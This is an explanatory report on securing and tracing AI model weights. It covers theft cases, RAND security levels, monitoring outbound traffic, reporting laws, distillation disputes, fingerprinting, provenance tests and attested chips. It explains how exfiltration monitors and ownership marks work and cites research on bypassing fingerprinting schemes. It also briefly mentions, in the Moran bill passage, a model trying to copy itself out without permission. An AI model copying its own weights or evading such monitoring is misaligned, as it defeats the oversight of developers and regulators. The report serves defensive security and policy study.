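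The absence of a public report is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because companies don't always disclose break-ins. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but did not reach the systems that hold the company's models. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, more than a year later.

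The closest public case in 2026 involves Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials, and it began notifying customers the next day. At that point it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 October the intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through a cloud supplier that had been attacked the day before. On 9 November Fireworks reported that the intruders had also accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

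The October notice may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it, with the weights taken only in the later intrusion, or investigators may not yet have found the evidence. Either way, an official who treated the notice as final would have had the wrong answer.

The intruders may still be able to use "incomplete" weights. A model with a third of its weights missing will not normally work, but Fireworks mostly runs open models that its customers have adapted, and an adaptation is often a small file that works together with the public original. If the missing part was the public original, the intruders could download it.

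Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed the breaches on a well-known criminal group that was after money. Such groups often reveal themselves by selling or misusing what they take. An intelligence service that wanted a model for its own analysts would not need to do either.

### How companies caught their own staff

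The best-documented insider case in AI concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. In December 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then searched its network records and found the uploads. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

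Google's systems had recorded the copying, but the search that exposed it came nineteen months after the first upload and about seven months after the last. If Google had deleted its network records after six months, as some companies do to save storage, the search would have found nothing.

A civil case shows that detection can be much faster. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential material in late July before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI says it found the copying a little over two weeks later, during a routine review of logs from its security software.

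Both employees had permission to read what they copied. A thief on the staff of Rook Security, the contractor that administers Tern Labs' servers, would have permission too. As in Snowden's case, a log of who opened the files would not be enough to show a theft.

### RAND's five security levels

How likely a developer is to stop a thief depends on who the thief is. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined five matching security levels that most of the field now uses as its standard. The table combines short definitions of the levels from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) with RAND's description of each attacker.

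| Level | What the defences can probably stop | RAND's sketch of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking units | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
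| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest of those units | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker than for the other levels. A developer at SL5 could "plausibly" claim to stop such operations, because the claim would be hard to test.

Developers have written these ideas into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Google's framework recommends security at RAND's level 2, 3 or 4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic uses its own scale. Its ASL-3 standard, which it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover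 states that design a new attack specifically for Anthropic, or insiders whom a state has recruited. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later, which would protect against states.

Anthropic, the company that has said the most about its security, acknowledges that the most capable thieves might succeed. An attacker skilled enough to get past its ASL-3 protections is probably also skilled enough to leave few traces, so Anthropic's reports might not reveal the theft.

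Outside reviewers have mostly had to judge developers' documents because they cannot inspect the defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 10 per cent on whether it had set a measurable threshold for its security, finding only a vague estimate of how many resources security should get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists frameworks from twelve developers and notes that some others have made no public commitments on security. It also found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audit for checking this.

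Models that a company uses only internally are a further gap. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that these may need stronger protection than the models it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay, treats OpenAI as an exception among developers in this respect and proposes that every developer's internal models should be able to withstand at least RAND's fourth group of attackers. As of July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still ranked securing weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field.

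No government certifies that a developer has reached any of the levels. If Tern wrote "SL3" on a form, that would be Tern's own assessment of its security.

### Watching how much data leaves

The faster the network connection, the less time a defender has to notice weights being copied out over it. Copying a two-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

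An alert that an engineer reads the next morning comes too late to stop a transfer over a fast connection, so software has to block the transfer automatically. Over a slow connection, someone who checked the traffic totals once a week would find the transfer when at most 38 per cent of the model had gone. A developer can keep the connection slow by capping the traffic that may leave the machines holding the weights.

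A text service can work with a very low cap on outgoing traffic. A token of text is about four bytes, so a server that generates 5,000 tokens a second sends out only 0.16 megabits a second. A cap of ten megabits a second would be about sixty times what it needs. If Tern capped the server at twice its normal traffic, sending out two terabytes would take nineteen months. Services that produce images or video send far more data and need looser caps.

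The cap has to apply to the whole data centre as well as to each server. A thousand servers allowed 10 megabits a second each can together send 10 gigabits a second, which brings the time back to 27 minutes. Even a tight cap on the total has to allow a popular service's ordinary traffic. A thousand of the text servers above would normally send 160 megabits a second between them, enough to carry two terabytes in about 28 hours.

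*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the outputs sent as a model's answers are ones the model would have produced. The stated aim is to make covert copying of the weights take days and years instead of minutes and hours, and so help move a developer from SL3 to SL4.

Volume monitoring also needs a custody record. Tern deliberately sends complete copies of its model to Baycloud, its cloud host, so detecting two terabytes leaving doesn't show whether Tern planned the transfer. If Tern logs the destination and time of each planned transfer beforehand, software can compare the log with the traffic and flag any transfer that wasn't logged. The register of copies that a regulator might ask for would therefore also help Tern's security staff.

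The monitor sees only the networks that Tern or Baycloud controls. It would not cover the defence ministry's isolated copy or a portable drive.

### What the law makes developers report

Suppose a Rook administrator copies Tern's weights, Tern finds out a week later, and nobody has been harmed yet. Whether Tern must tell a regulator depends on which rules apply.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would have given developers 72 hours to report theft of, accidental release of, or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The requirement would have applied only if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, but the harm itself need not have occurred.

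The New York State Legislature's amended text keeps the 72-hour deadline but covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Tern would not have to report the theft alone. If a terrorist group used the stolen copy eight months later and injured two hundred people, Tern would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that its model was involved, and the police would probably have contacted it by then.

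The amended text also has a 24-hour reporting rule for any "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights does not become a critical safety incident until somebody has been injured, unless it fits another part of the definition, so a dangerous theft that has not yet hurt anybody may fall outside the rule. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

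California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, has the same condition of death or bodily injury. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the condition and makes unauthorised access to the weights a reportable incident by itself. Tern would have 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe that the administrator had opened files without permission. The maximum penalty is $1 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. The trigger is so wide that an engineer who opens the wrong folder by mistake might also count. A busy developer could file dozens of these reports a year, and an office that receives mostly trivial reports may lose track of the serious ones, as the American drug agency did when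 it mislaid its warnings about suspicious opioid orders.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in the U.S. House in June 2026, is meant to separate serious attempts from trivial ones. It covers unauthorised access, theft, and attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a credible prospect of success. It also covers evidence that weights have left the developer's systems, and a model that seems to be trying to copy itself out without permission. A near miss counts if only luck prevented an incident. Developers would have seven days to report, or less if the danger is continuing.

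Under the Moran bill, neither the government nor private litigants could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, although they could still rely on facts they had found independently. A company that fears lawsuits would therefore risk less by reporting honestly. The bill defines weights as the numbers "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model", so the incomplete files in the Fireworks case might not count as weights, depending on how much was missing.

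| Text | When a theft of weights becomes reportable | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first version | When it gives evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Replaced by the amended text |
| New York, amended | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | From 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
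| FRONTIER Act, July text | On any unauthorised access | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Before Congress, since revised |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June text | On access, theft or a credible attempt | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or continuing danger | Before Congress |
| EU code of practice | On a serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Voluntary |

All of these texts put the duty to report on the developer. If intruders copied Tern's model from Baycloud's servers, Baycloud would see the evidence first but would not have to report it to these regulators. The developer's deadline runs from when it learns of the theft or has good reason to believe it happened, so Baycloud could wait a month to tell Tern, and Tern could still report on time. Only the contract between the two companies, which is normally secret, would oblige Baycloud to tell Tern sooner.

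### Distillation

A developer can also lose much of a model's value even if every copy of the weights stays where it should be. A rival can train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation, and pick up some of the original's skill. The rival still needs chips for training, but it can skip part of the most expensive research.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government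 probably knew about it. They also named Claude Fable 5 as a source of training data for Kimi K3.

The warning was based partly on intelligence that the agencies did not publish, and some of the warning's details are odd. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Fable 5 had still been one of Anthropic's two newest models in mid-June, when Anthropic switched it off for over two weeks. That left Moonshot little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, though a developer can add such data near the end of training.

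In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had set up more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and prompted Claude more than 16 million times (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba did not immediately respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about the accusation. When American officials made claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

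China's government rejected the September warning. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", although she said she had not read the specific reports (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

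The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call it a legitimate technique. They object to the fake accounts, the disguised locations and the breach of the developers' terms. An ownership check on customers might sometimes show who they were. A custody record cannot help, because the model's answers went to paying accounts and the weights never moved.

Volume monitoring would not catch distillation either. If the 28 million responses averaged a thousand tokens each, they would come to about 112 gigabytes of text, roughly an eighteenth of the size of a two-terabyte model, and would look like ordinary customer use. Yet the developer has unusually good records of distillation, since every question and answer passes through its servers. Anthropic could count the exchanges to the nearest million. But none of the American incident rules above clearly requires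 a developer to report such exchanges, because a user who reads answers has no access to the weights.

### What a truthful developer would know

Suppose New York dropped its condition about injury and asked Tern, under penalty, to report every theft it knew of. Tern answers honestly.

| What happened | Would Tern know? |
|---|---|
| Somebody posted the weights online | Yes, within days, as Meta and Mistral did |
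| Criminals broke into Tern's own servers | Often, though the full extent might take weeks to establish |
| Criminals broke into Baycloud | Only if Baycloud noticed and told Tern |
| An employee copied the files | Perhaps, sooner if somebody reads the logs regularly |
| An administrator copied the ministry's isolated copy | Probably not |
| A foreign intelligence service copied the files and kept quiet | Probably not |
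| A rival distilled the model | Often the traffic, less often who was behind it |

Thefts by a hostile state worry governments most, and they are among those Tern is least likely to know about, because such a state would have the skill to avoid notice and a reason to stay silent afterwards.

An honest "none known" is stronger evidence against theft when the developer is more likely to notice one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has stolen Tern's model, and that Tern would have noticed three thefts in ten. Out of a thousand developers in Tern's position, a hundred would have had their weights stolen. Thirty of those would know and report it. The other seventy would answer "none known", as would the nine hundred whose weights had not been stolen. Tern's answer should therefore lower the official's estimate to 70 in 970, or about 7 per cent. If Tern would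 have noticed nine thefts in ten, the same answer should lower it to about 1 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show that the official can't learn much from Tern's answer without knowing how good its detection is. Tern could help by stating which machines it logs, how long it keeps the logs, who reviews them and whether Baycloud has promised to tell it about security breaches. An inspector could check most of that without having to detect a theft.

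## Can technical checks show who holds a model?

An official would still have to trust Tern Labs' account of its own logs. Other checks examine the weight files, the running model or the chips, so they depend less on the holder's honesty. But they all require access to what they examine, and a thief who runs a copy on a private machine doesn't give inspectors any.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Tern can therefore file a digest with a regulator in January without revealing its weights. If an inspector computes the digest from Tern's files in June and it matches,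 Tern has exactly the files it committed to in January.

The digest alone does not prove possession, because anybody can copy its 64 characters. An inspector who is not allowed to read the whole file can ask for pieces of it. Tern splits the weights into small blocks, hashes each one, and combines the results into a single digest, which it files. The inspector picks blocks at random, and Tern produces each block with the few intermediate digests that link it to the filed digest. If Tern were missing 1 per cent of the blocks, its chance of answering all of 500 requests would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

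Tern could also pass by fetching the blocks from Baycloud while the inspector waited, so the test shows that Tern can access the file but not where the file is stored. The test also does not show how many copies exist, because every copy has the same digest, which a thief with a copy could compute too.

Hash checks are very good at confirming that a system is the one somebody declared. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) compared such a check with four evaluators that saw only a system's answers. The check rejected all six altered deployments, while the evaluators accepted some. The more capable evaluators accepted more, perhaps because a good judge will accept a good answer from any system. Scoring strict enough to reject all six also rejected the unaltered system.

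But compressing the weights or training them slightly further changes the digest. An inspector cannot get around this by repeating the training run, because random choices in training and small differences between chips usually lead to slightly different weights, as Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoLO*.

### Marking each licensee's copy

Tern can tell a leak at Baycloud from one at the defence ministry only if it marks each copy differently before delivery. Mistral had marked the copy that leaked in 2024.

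One common method is to plant fingerprints, which are secret pairs of a prompt and a response. Tern trains Baycloud's copy a little further until it gives the chosen response to each of Baycloud's secret prompts, then does the same to the ministry's copy with different pairs. If an unknown service starts selling a model that resembles Tern's, Tern opens an account, sends the prompts and checks whose secret responses it gets. Tern can do this without the model files or the service's cooperation.

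A match shows that the service can reach the model, but not that it holds the weights. The service might be forwarding its customers' questions to Baycloud. Tern could rule this out by asking Baycloud to search its logs for the secret prompts.

Fingerprints are hard to design. A prompt made of random words produces a durable fingerprint, but a host can easily recognise and block it. An ordinary sentence paired with a random response is harder to spot, but teaching a model many such pairs makes it worse at other tasks. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found a compromise. They ranked the model's own predictions for the next word, skipped the likeliest ones, which together accounted for 80 per cent of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. This gives a sensible but slightly unusual continuation. They planted 24,576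 of these fingerprints, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, in a Llama model with eight billion weights without much loss of ability.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a licensing scheme, OML 1.0, built around such fingerprints. Each licensee must get a signed permission for every question it answers. Testers pose as customers and send secret prompts. If a planted response comes back and there is no matching permission, the licensee has broken the agreement and loses a deposit. A licensee that skipped the permission for 1.4 per cent of questions would have less than a one in a million chance of passing 1,024 such tests.

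That calculation assumes that all 1,024 fingerprints still work. Cheng and colleagues checked this by training marked models further on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a licensee might do to adapt a model to its business:

| Fingerprints planted | Still working after further training | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98 per cent |
| 256 | 254 | 99 per cent |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70 per cent |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47 per cent |
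| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26 per cent |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14 per cent |

With 712 working fingerprints, the same dishonest licensee would escape about once in 23,000 attempts, which is still a strong deterrent. Later fingerprint designs last longer. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) reports that about 4,000 slightly unusual fingerprints survived further training, compared with fewer than 100 that paired ordinary sentences with random responses.

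Other ordinary changes disable some fingerprints. Hosts often add hidden instructions to every question, and in one test by Nasery and colleagues this cut the share of working fingerprints from 99 to 55 per cent. When the model had been trained beforehand on a variety of such instructions, 98 per cent still worked. They also merged the marked model with an unmarked relative by averaging the two sets of weights. An equal blend kept 61 per cent of the fingerprints, and a blend with a fifth of the marked model kept about 11 per cent.

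### Licensees who compare copies

Two licensees can evade fingerprint checks much better together than alone. Suppose each fingerprint is in only one copy, and Baycloud and the ministry send every question to both copies and refuse to answer when the responses differ. Tern will then never see a planted response.

Nasery and colleagues dealt with this by putting each fingerprint into several randomly chosen copies. They simulated 2,048 copies, each carrying about 24 per cent of a common pool of fingerprints. With a pool of 2,048 fingerprints, three colluding licensees share 29 on average (2,048 × 0.243³). Their copies agree on those 29, so the service gives the planted responses. Each time Tern sees one, it adds a point to every copy that carries that fingerprint. The colluders each end up with about 29 points, and a typical innocent copy with about seven. In the tests, this nearly always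 identified one of three colluders once the pool was larger than 2,048.

The method is not guaranteed to find all the colluders, and it relies on the assumption that they answer whenever their copies agree. Larger groups also require many more fingerprints, and the published guarantee needs roughly 25 times as many for four colluders as for three. However, a group of four would have to run four copies of the model for every question, which most commercial pirates could not afford.

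### Marks that travel with the model

*CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) uses a different kind of mark, a block of data called a passport, without which the model performs badly. Each licensee gets its own version of the model, its own passport and a certificate. CHIP uses a chameleon hash, whose secret key lets the owner easily find different inputs that give the same digest, which nobody can do with an ordinary hash function. The owner can therefore issue many passports that all match one signature built into the model, while nobody else can forge one. If a licensee resells its copy, the passport and certificate identify the licensee.

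A buyer who receives the passport with the model can still run it, so the scheme is better at tracing resales than preventing them. Xu and colleagues tested it on image and graph classifiers, not on language models.

PoLO is meant to show who trained a model. It divides training into stages and embeds a mark at each stage, derived from a hash of the previous one, so a forger has to reproduce the whole chain. Deng and colleagues detected the owner's mark with 99 per cent accuracy, and with more than 90 per cent after attacks. Forging the chain took 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as honest training. The chain would help Tern if a thief claimed to have trained the model, but it could not identify the source of a leak because every licensee's copy would carry the same chain.

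The largest models in those tests were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. The design also assumes that a thief wants to sell the model in a marketplace that checks for marks. It explicitly excludes grey markets and internal theft, so it does not cover most of the thefts that worry governments.

### Thieves who try to remove the marks

Most of these results come from licensees who changed the model for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a host tries to avoid detection. The researchers completely bypassed all ten of the recently published fingerprinting schemes they attacked, while keeping the model useful to customers. Four of the five researchers had also worked on OML, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of fingerprints.

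Each test also uses up some of the owner's evidence. Once Tern shows a licensee the prompt and response that identified the model, the licensee can block that prompt, and so can anyone else who hears of it. An owner therefore needs many secret fingerprints and has to use them sparingly.

A related technique is to watermark a model's text by slightly shifting its choice of words, so that somebody can recognise the text later without querying the model. But users can remove, forge or weaken watermarks with fairly simple editing, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A watermark can also pass to another model that trains on the marked text, so finding one does not show that anybody copied the weights.

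### How unlikely is an accidental match?

Suppose Tern sends a suspect service ten secret prompts and gets all ten planted responses. If an unrelated model would give each response 1 per cent of the time, and the matches are independent, the chance of it giving all ten is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. The 1 per cent is realistic, since *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reported an average chance of 1.4 per cent for a planted response, measured on the model before planting.

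The matches may not be independent, because one cause can produce all ten. Two developers may have trained on the same web pages, or one may have trained on the other's answers. Suppose one unrelated model in a thousand was trained on so much of the same material that it gives each planted response nine times in ten. The chance of ten accidental matches is then at least 0.001 × 0.9^10, or about one in 2,900. Ten more prompts would lower that minimum only to about one in 8,200, because the shared material would usually produce those matches too.

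Choosing the responses at random solves most of this problem. If the owner secretly draws each response from three plausible candidates, an unrelated model will match it at most one time in three on average, whatever its training data. The probability of matching on all ten prompts in a test is then at most (1/3)^10, or one in 59,000, and for thirty prompts it is less than one in a hundred trillion. This bound is far weaker than 10^-20 for ten prompts, but it does not depend on what the two developers read. It fails if the suspect model was trained on the marked model's answers, since it could then have learned the planted responses without anyone copying the weights.

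The owner could also cheat by collecting the suspect's answers and then claiming to have planted them. Tern can prevent this suspicion by filing a digest of its secret list with the regulator before delivering any copies. At a hearing, it reveals the list so that anyone can check that it matches the digest.

Testing unrelated models is a useful check on the theory, but it takes many models. Nasery and colleagues used 14. Even if none had matched by accident, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 19 per cent.

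### Inferring that one model descends from another

An insider who copies the weights from Tern's training cluster gets them as they were before Tern planted any marks. A lineage test looks for natural similarities between models instead. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared how often two models gave similar outputs with how often unrelated models did. They tested more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs.

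*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's mistakes, because good models tend to share the right answers. It looks for multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly and with confidence, giving the same answer when the options are reordered. Some wrong answers are common to many models because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is mistaken or one option is especially tempting. *Stemma* removes many of these by checking that an unrelated model doesn't give the same answer.

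In one example, a derived model matched the original's answers on 39 of 40 selected questions. An unrelated model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

A 1 per cent error rate is acceptable for testing one suspect model but too high for searching a website full of models. If an official tested 2,000 models, ten of which descended from Tern's, the method would find about nine of the ten and also flag about twenty unrelated models, so every flagged model would need further investigation. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's owner is not trying to evade the test, but a careful thief could change how the model answers questions that look like a test.

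*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes a test that accounts for shared training material. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and the examples used last in training leave the strongest traces in a model. If a suspect model's text resembles the later examples in Tern's run more than the earlier ones, the two models are probably related. Another developer might have used all the same documents, but would not have used them in the same random order. Tern would need to have kept a record of that order.

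### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A public dispute in South Korea showed how badly a similarity score can mislead. On 1 January 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model by its Korean rival Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The claim mattered because Upstage was in a national project that required developers to train their models from scratch. The evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between certain weights in the two models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

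The weights belong to LayerNorm, a part of the model that rescales numbers as they pass through. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained that the comparison was misleading because in many models these weights are nearly all positive and lie in a narrow range, so unrelated models also score highly. Two unrelated lists of numbers that average 0.5 and typically vary by 0.1 have a similarity of 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.1²), or about 96 per cent. The score means little without scores from other pairs of models for comparison.

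Upstage replied within a day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and intermediate versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online, Digital Today reported. Asia Business Daily described the dispute as settled.

Upstage's records showed how the model had come to have its weights, which the similarity score could not show. But researchers have shown that a plausible training history can be forged. Filing a digest of each intermediate version during training would make forgery harder, because the forger would have to start before anyone had made an accusation.

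### Keys that only approved chips receive

The checks so far look for a copy that has already gone astray. Some hardware can keep a licensee from ever having a readable copy. If Tern used it at Baycloud, it would work like this:

1. Tern encrypts the weights, sends them to Baycloud and keeps the key.
2. A chip in Baycloud's data centre starts in a protected mode and produces an attestation, a statement of the software it is running, signed with a private key held in the chip.
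3. Tern's server checks the signature, compares the software with an approved version, and sends the key to the chip over an encrypted connection.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model. Baycloud's staff see only the encrypted files.

Tern's server would also log every chip that received the key, which comes close to a custody record for usable copies. The log would not cover copies that left Tern before encryption, and those would run on any suitable chip.

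NVIDIA sells chips with such a mode under the name Confidential Computing, and Google's connected version of Gemini relies on the same approach. Cheng and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote that suitable graphics chips were not yet commercially available. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) caution in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could sign false attestations, and Tern's server would then send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

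Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because the computer works on encrypted numbers throughout. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing, so an answer that now takes one second would take from about 17 minutes to 28 hours.

Several other ideas are only proposals. One would estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less would put the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. This also relies on the chip's private key staying secret, since someone who stole the key could answer from anywhere.

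Model locking goes further and ties a model to approved machines, or restricts machines to approved models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include it in a plan for pausing dangerous training runs, but acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that restrictions on which models a machine can run would take two to six years to develop. These restrictions would also have to cover nearly every AI chip in the world, because a stolen model would run on any chips left out. Scher and Thiergart consider this infeasible for models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

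One speculative proposal is to run one layer of a model in a monitored data centre and the rest anywhere. Every user would then have to go through the monitored site, as long as nobody could reconstruct that layer.

### Inspection under an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyze a case in which two governments, such as the United States and China, have agreed to limit AI and suspect each other of cheating. This is a harder case than a company reporting to its own regulator.

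If an agreement restricts how a model may be used, inspectors need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart find it most promising to keep the weights in a few monitored places, ideally never letting them leave the data centre where they were trained. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Inspectors could visit, count the chips, install cameras and watch the network connections. They could also confirm that the model they test is the one in use by comparing digests inside a protected chip, without revealing the weights to either side.

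The security of those sites has to satisfy the rival government as well as the owner. A company normally protects its weights from outsiders, but under a treaty the main suspects are the company and its own government, who would gain most from a hidden copy and have the passwords. Beijing could not rely on an American auditor's certificate to rule out a copy made by the American government. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to examine the security arrangements in person, and perhaps help run them, which could give them a chance to steal the weights.

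Inspecting the copy of o3 at Los Alamos would be especially difficult, because no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into a nuclear weapons laboratory. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this reason.

An agreement signed after a model was trained could not rule out copies made before the signing. The arrangement would work best for future models, with inspectors present from the start of training. It could not work for models whose weights are already public.

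Scher and Thiergart rate two low-tech measures as feasible within a year: protecting whistleblowers, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and letting inspectors interview staff in neutral places. John Walker's ex-wife, rather than an inventory, exposed his spying. A hidden copy of a model would also need people to store and run it, and some of them might talk.

### What each method can establish

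In the table, identity means knowing which model, or which licensee's copy, a party has.

| Method | Possession | Identity | Location | Exclusive possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, if an inspector tests the files | Yes, for that exact version | No | No |
| Planted fingerprints | Only that a service can reach the model | Yes, often down to the licensee, unless somebody removes the marks | No | No |
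| Lineage test | Only that a service uses a related model | Probable ancestor, not which copy | No | No |
| Keys released to attested chips | Yes, for each chip that received the key | Yes | Not yet; location checks are only a proposal | No, but licensees cannot easily make other usable copies |
| Inspection of a few monitored sites | Yes | Yes, with digests | Yes, for declared copies | Good evidence if monitoring began before training, otherwise weak |

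## What could a reporting scheme for weights realistically achieve?

Inspectors can compare digests, test fingerprints or watch network traffic only if they know which company or data centre to go to. A reporting scheme could give them a list of those companies and data centres. Several writers have proposed national registers of AI models, but most of these would record what a model can do and how its developer tested it, not who has copies of it.

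### Proposals for registers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has worked on the best-known proposals. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) suggested that developers register models above a certain size with a national office. They set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments knew little about larger models. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

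*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues including Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design. Developers would register a model before releasing it, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A company with many similar models could group them and keep full entries only for the most capable. Each entry would cover the developer, the number of weights, the computing power and data used in training, the test results and the security standards protecting the model. The summary list of fields omits hosts, licensees and the location of copies. An official who looked up Tern Labs, the invented developer, would learn how Tern protects its weights, but not that Baycloud and a defence ministry also have them.

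American laboratories must answer questions about dangerous pathogens, such as who has access to them. If officials asked the same questions about weights, the answers would provide a custody record.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration partly through customers, as would Hadfield (2026) in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Hadfield compares a buyer's duty to check that a model is registered with an employer's duty to check that a new worker may legally work. Software might check the registration every time a customer sends a question to the model. If the government suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model, so registration would also work as an "off-switch".

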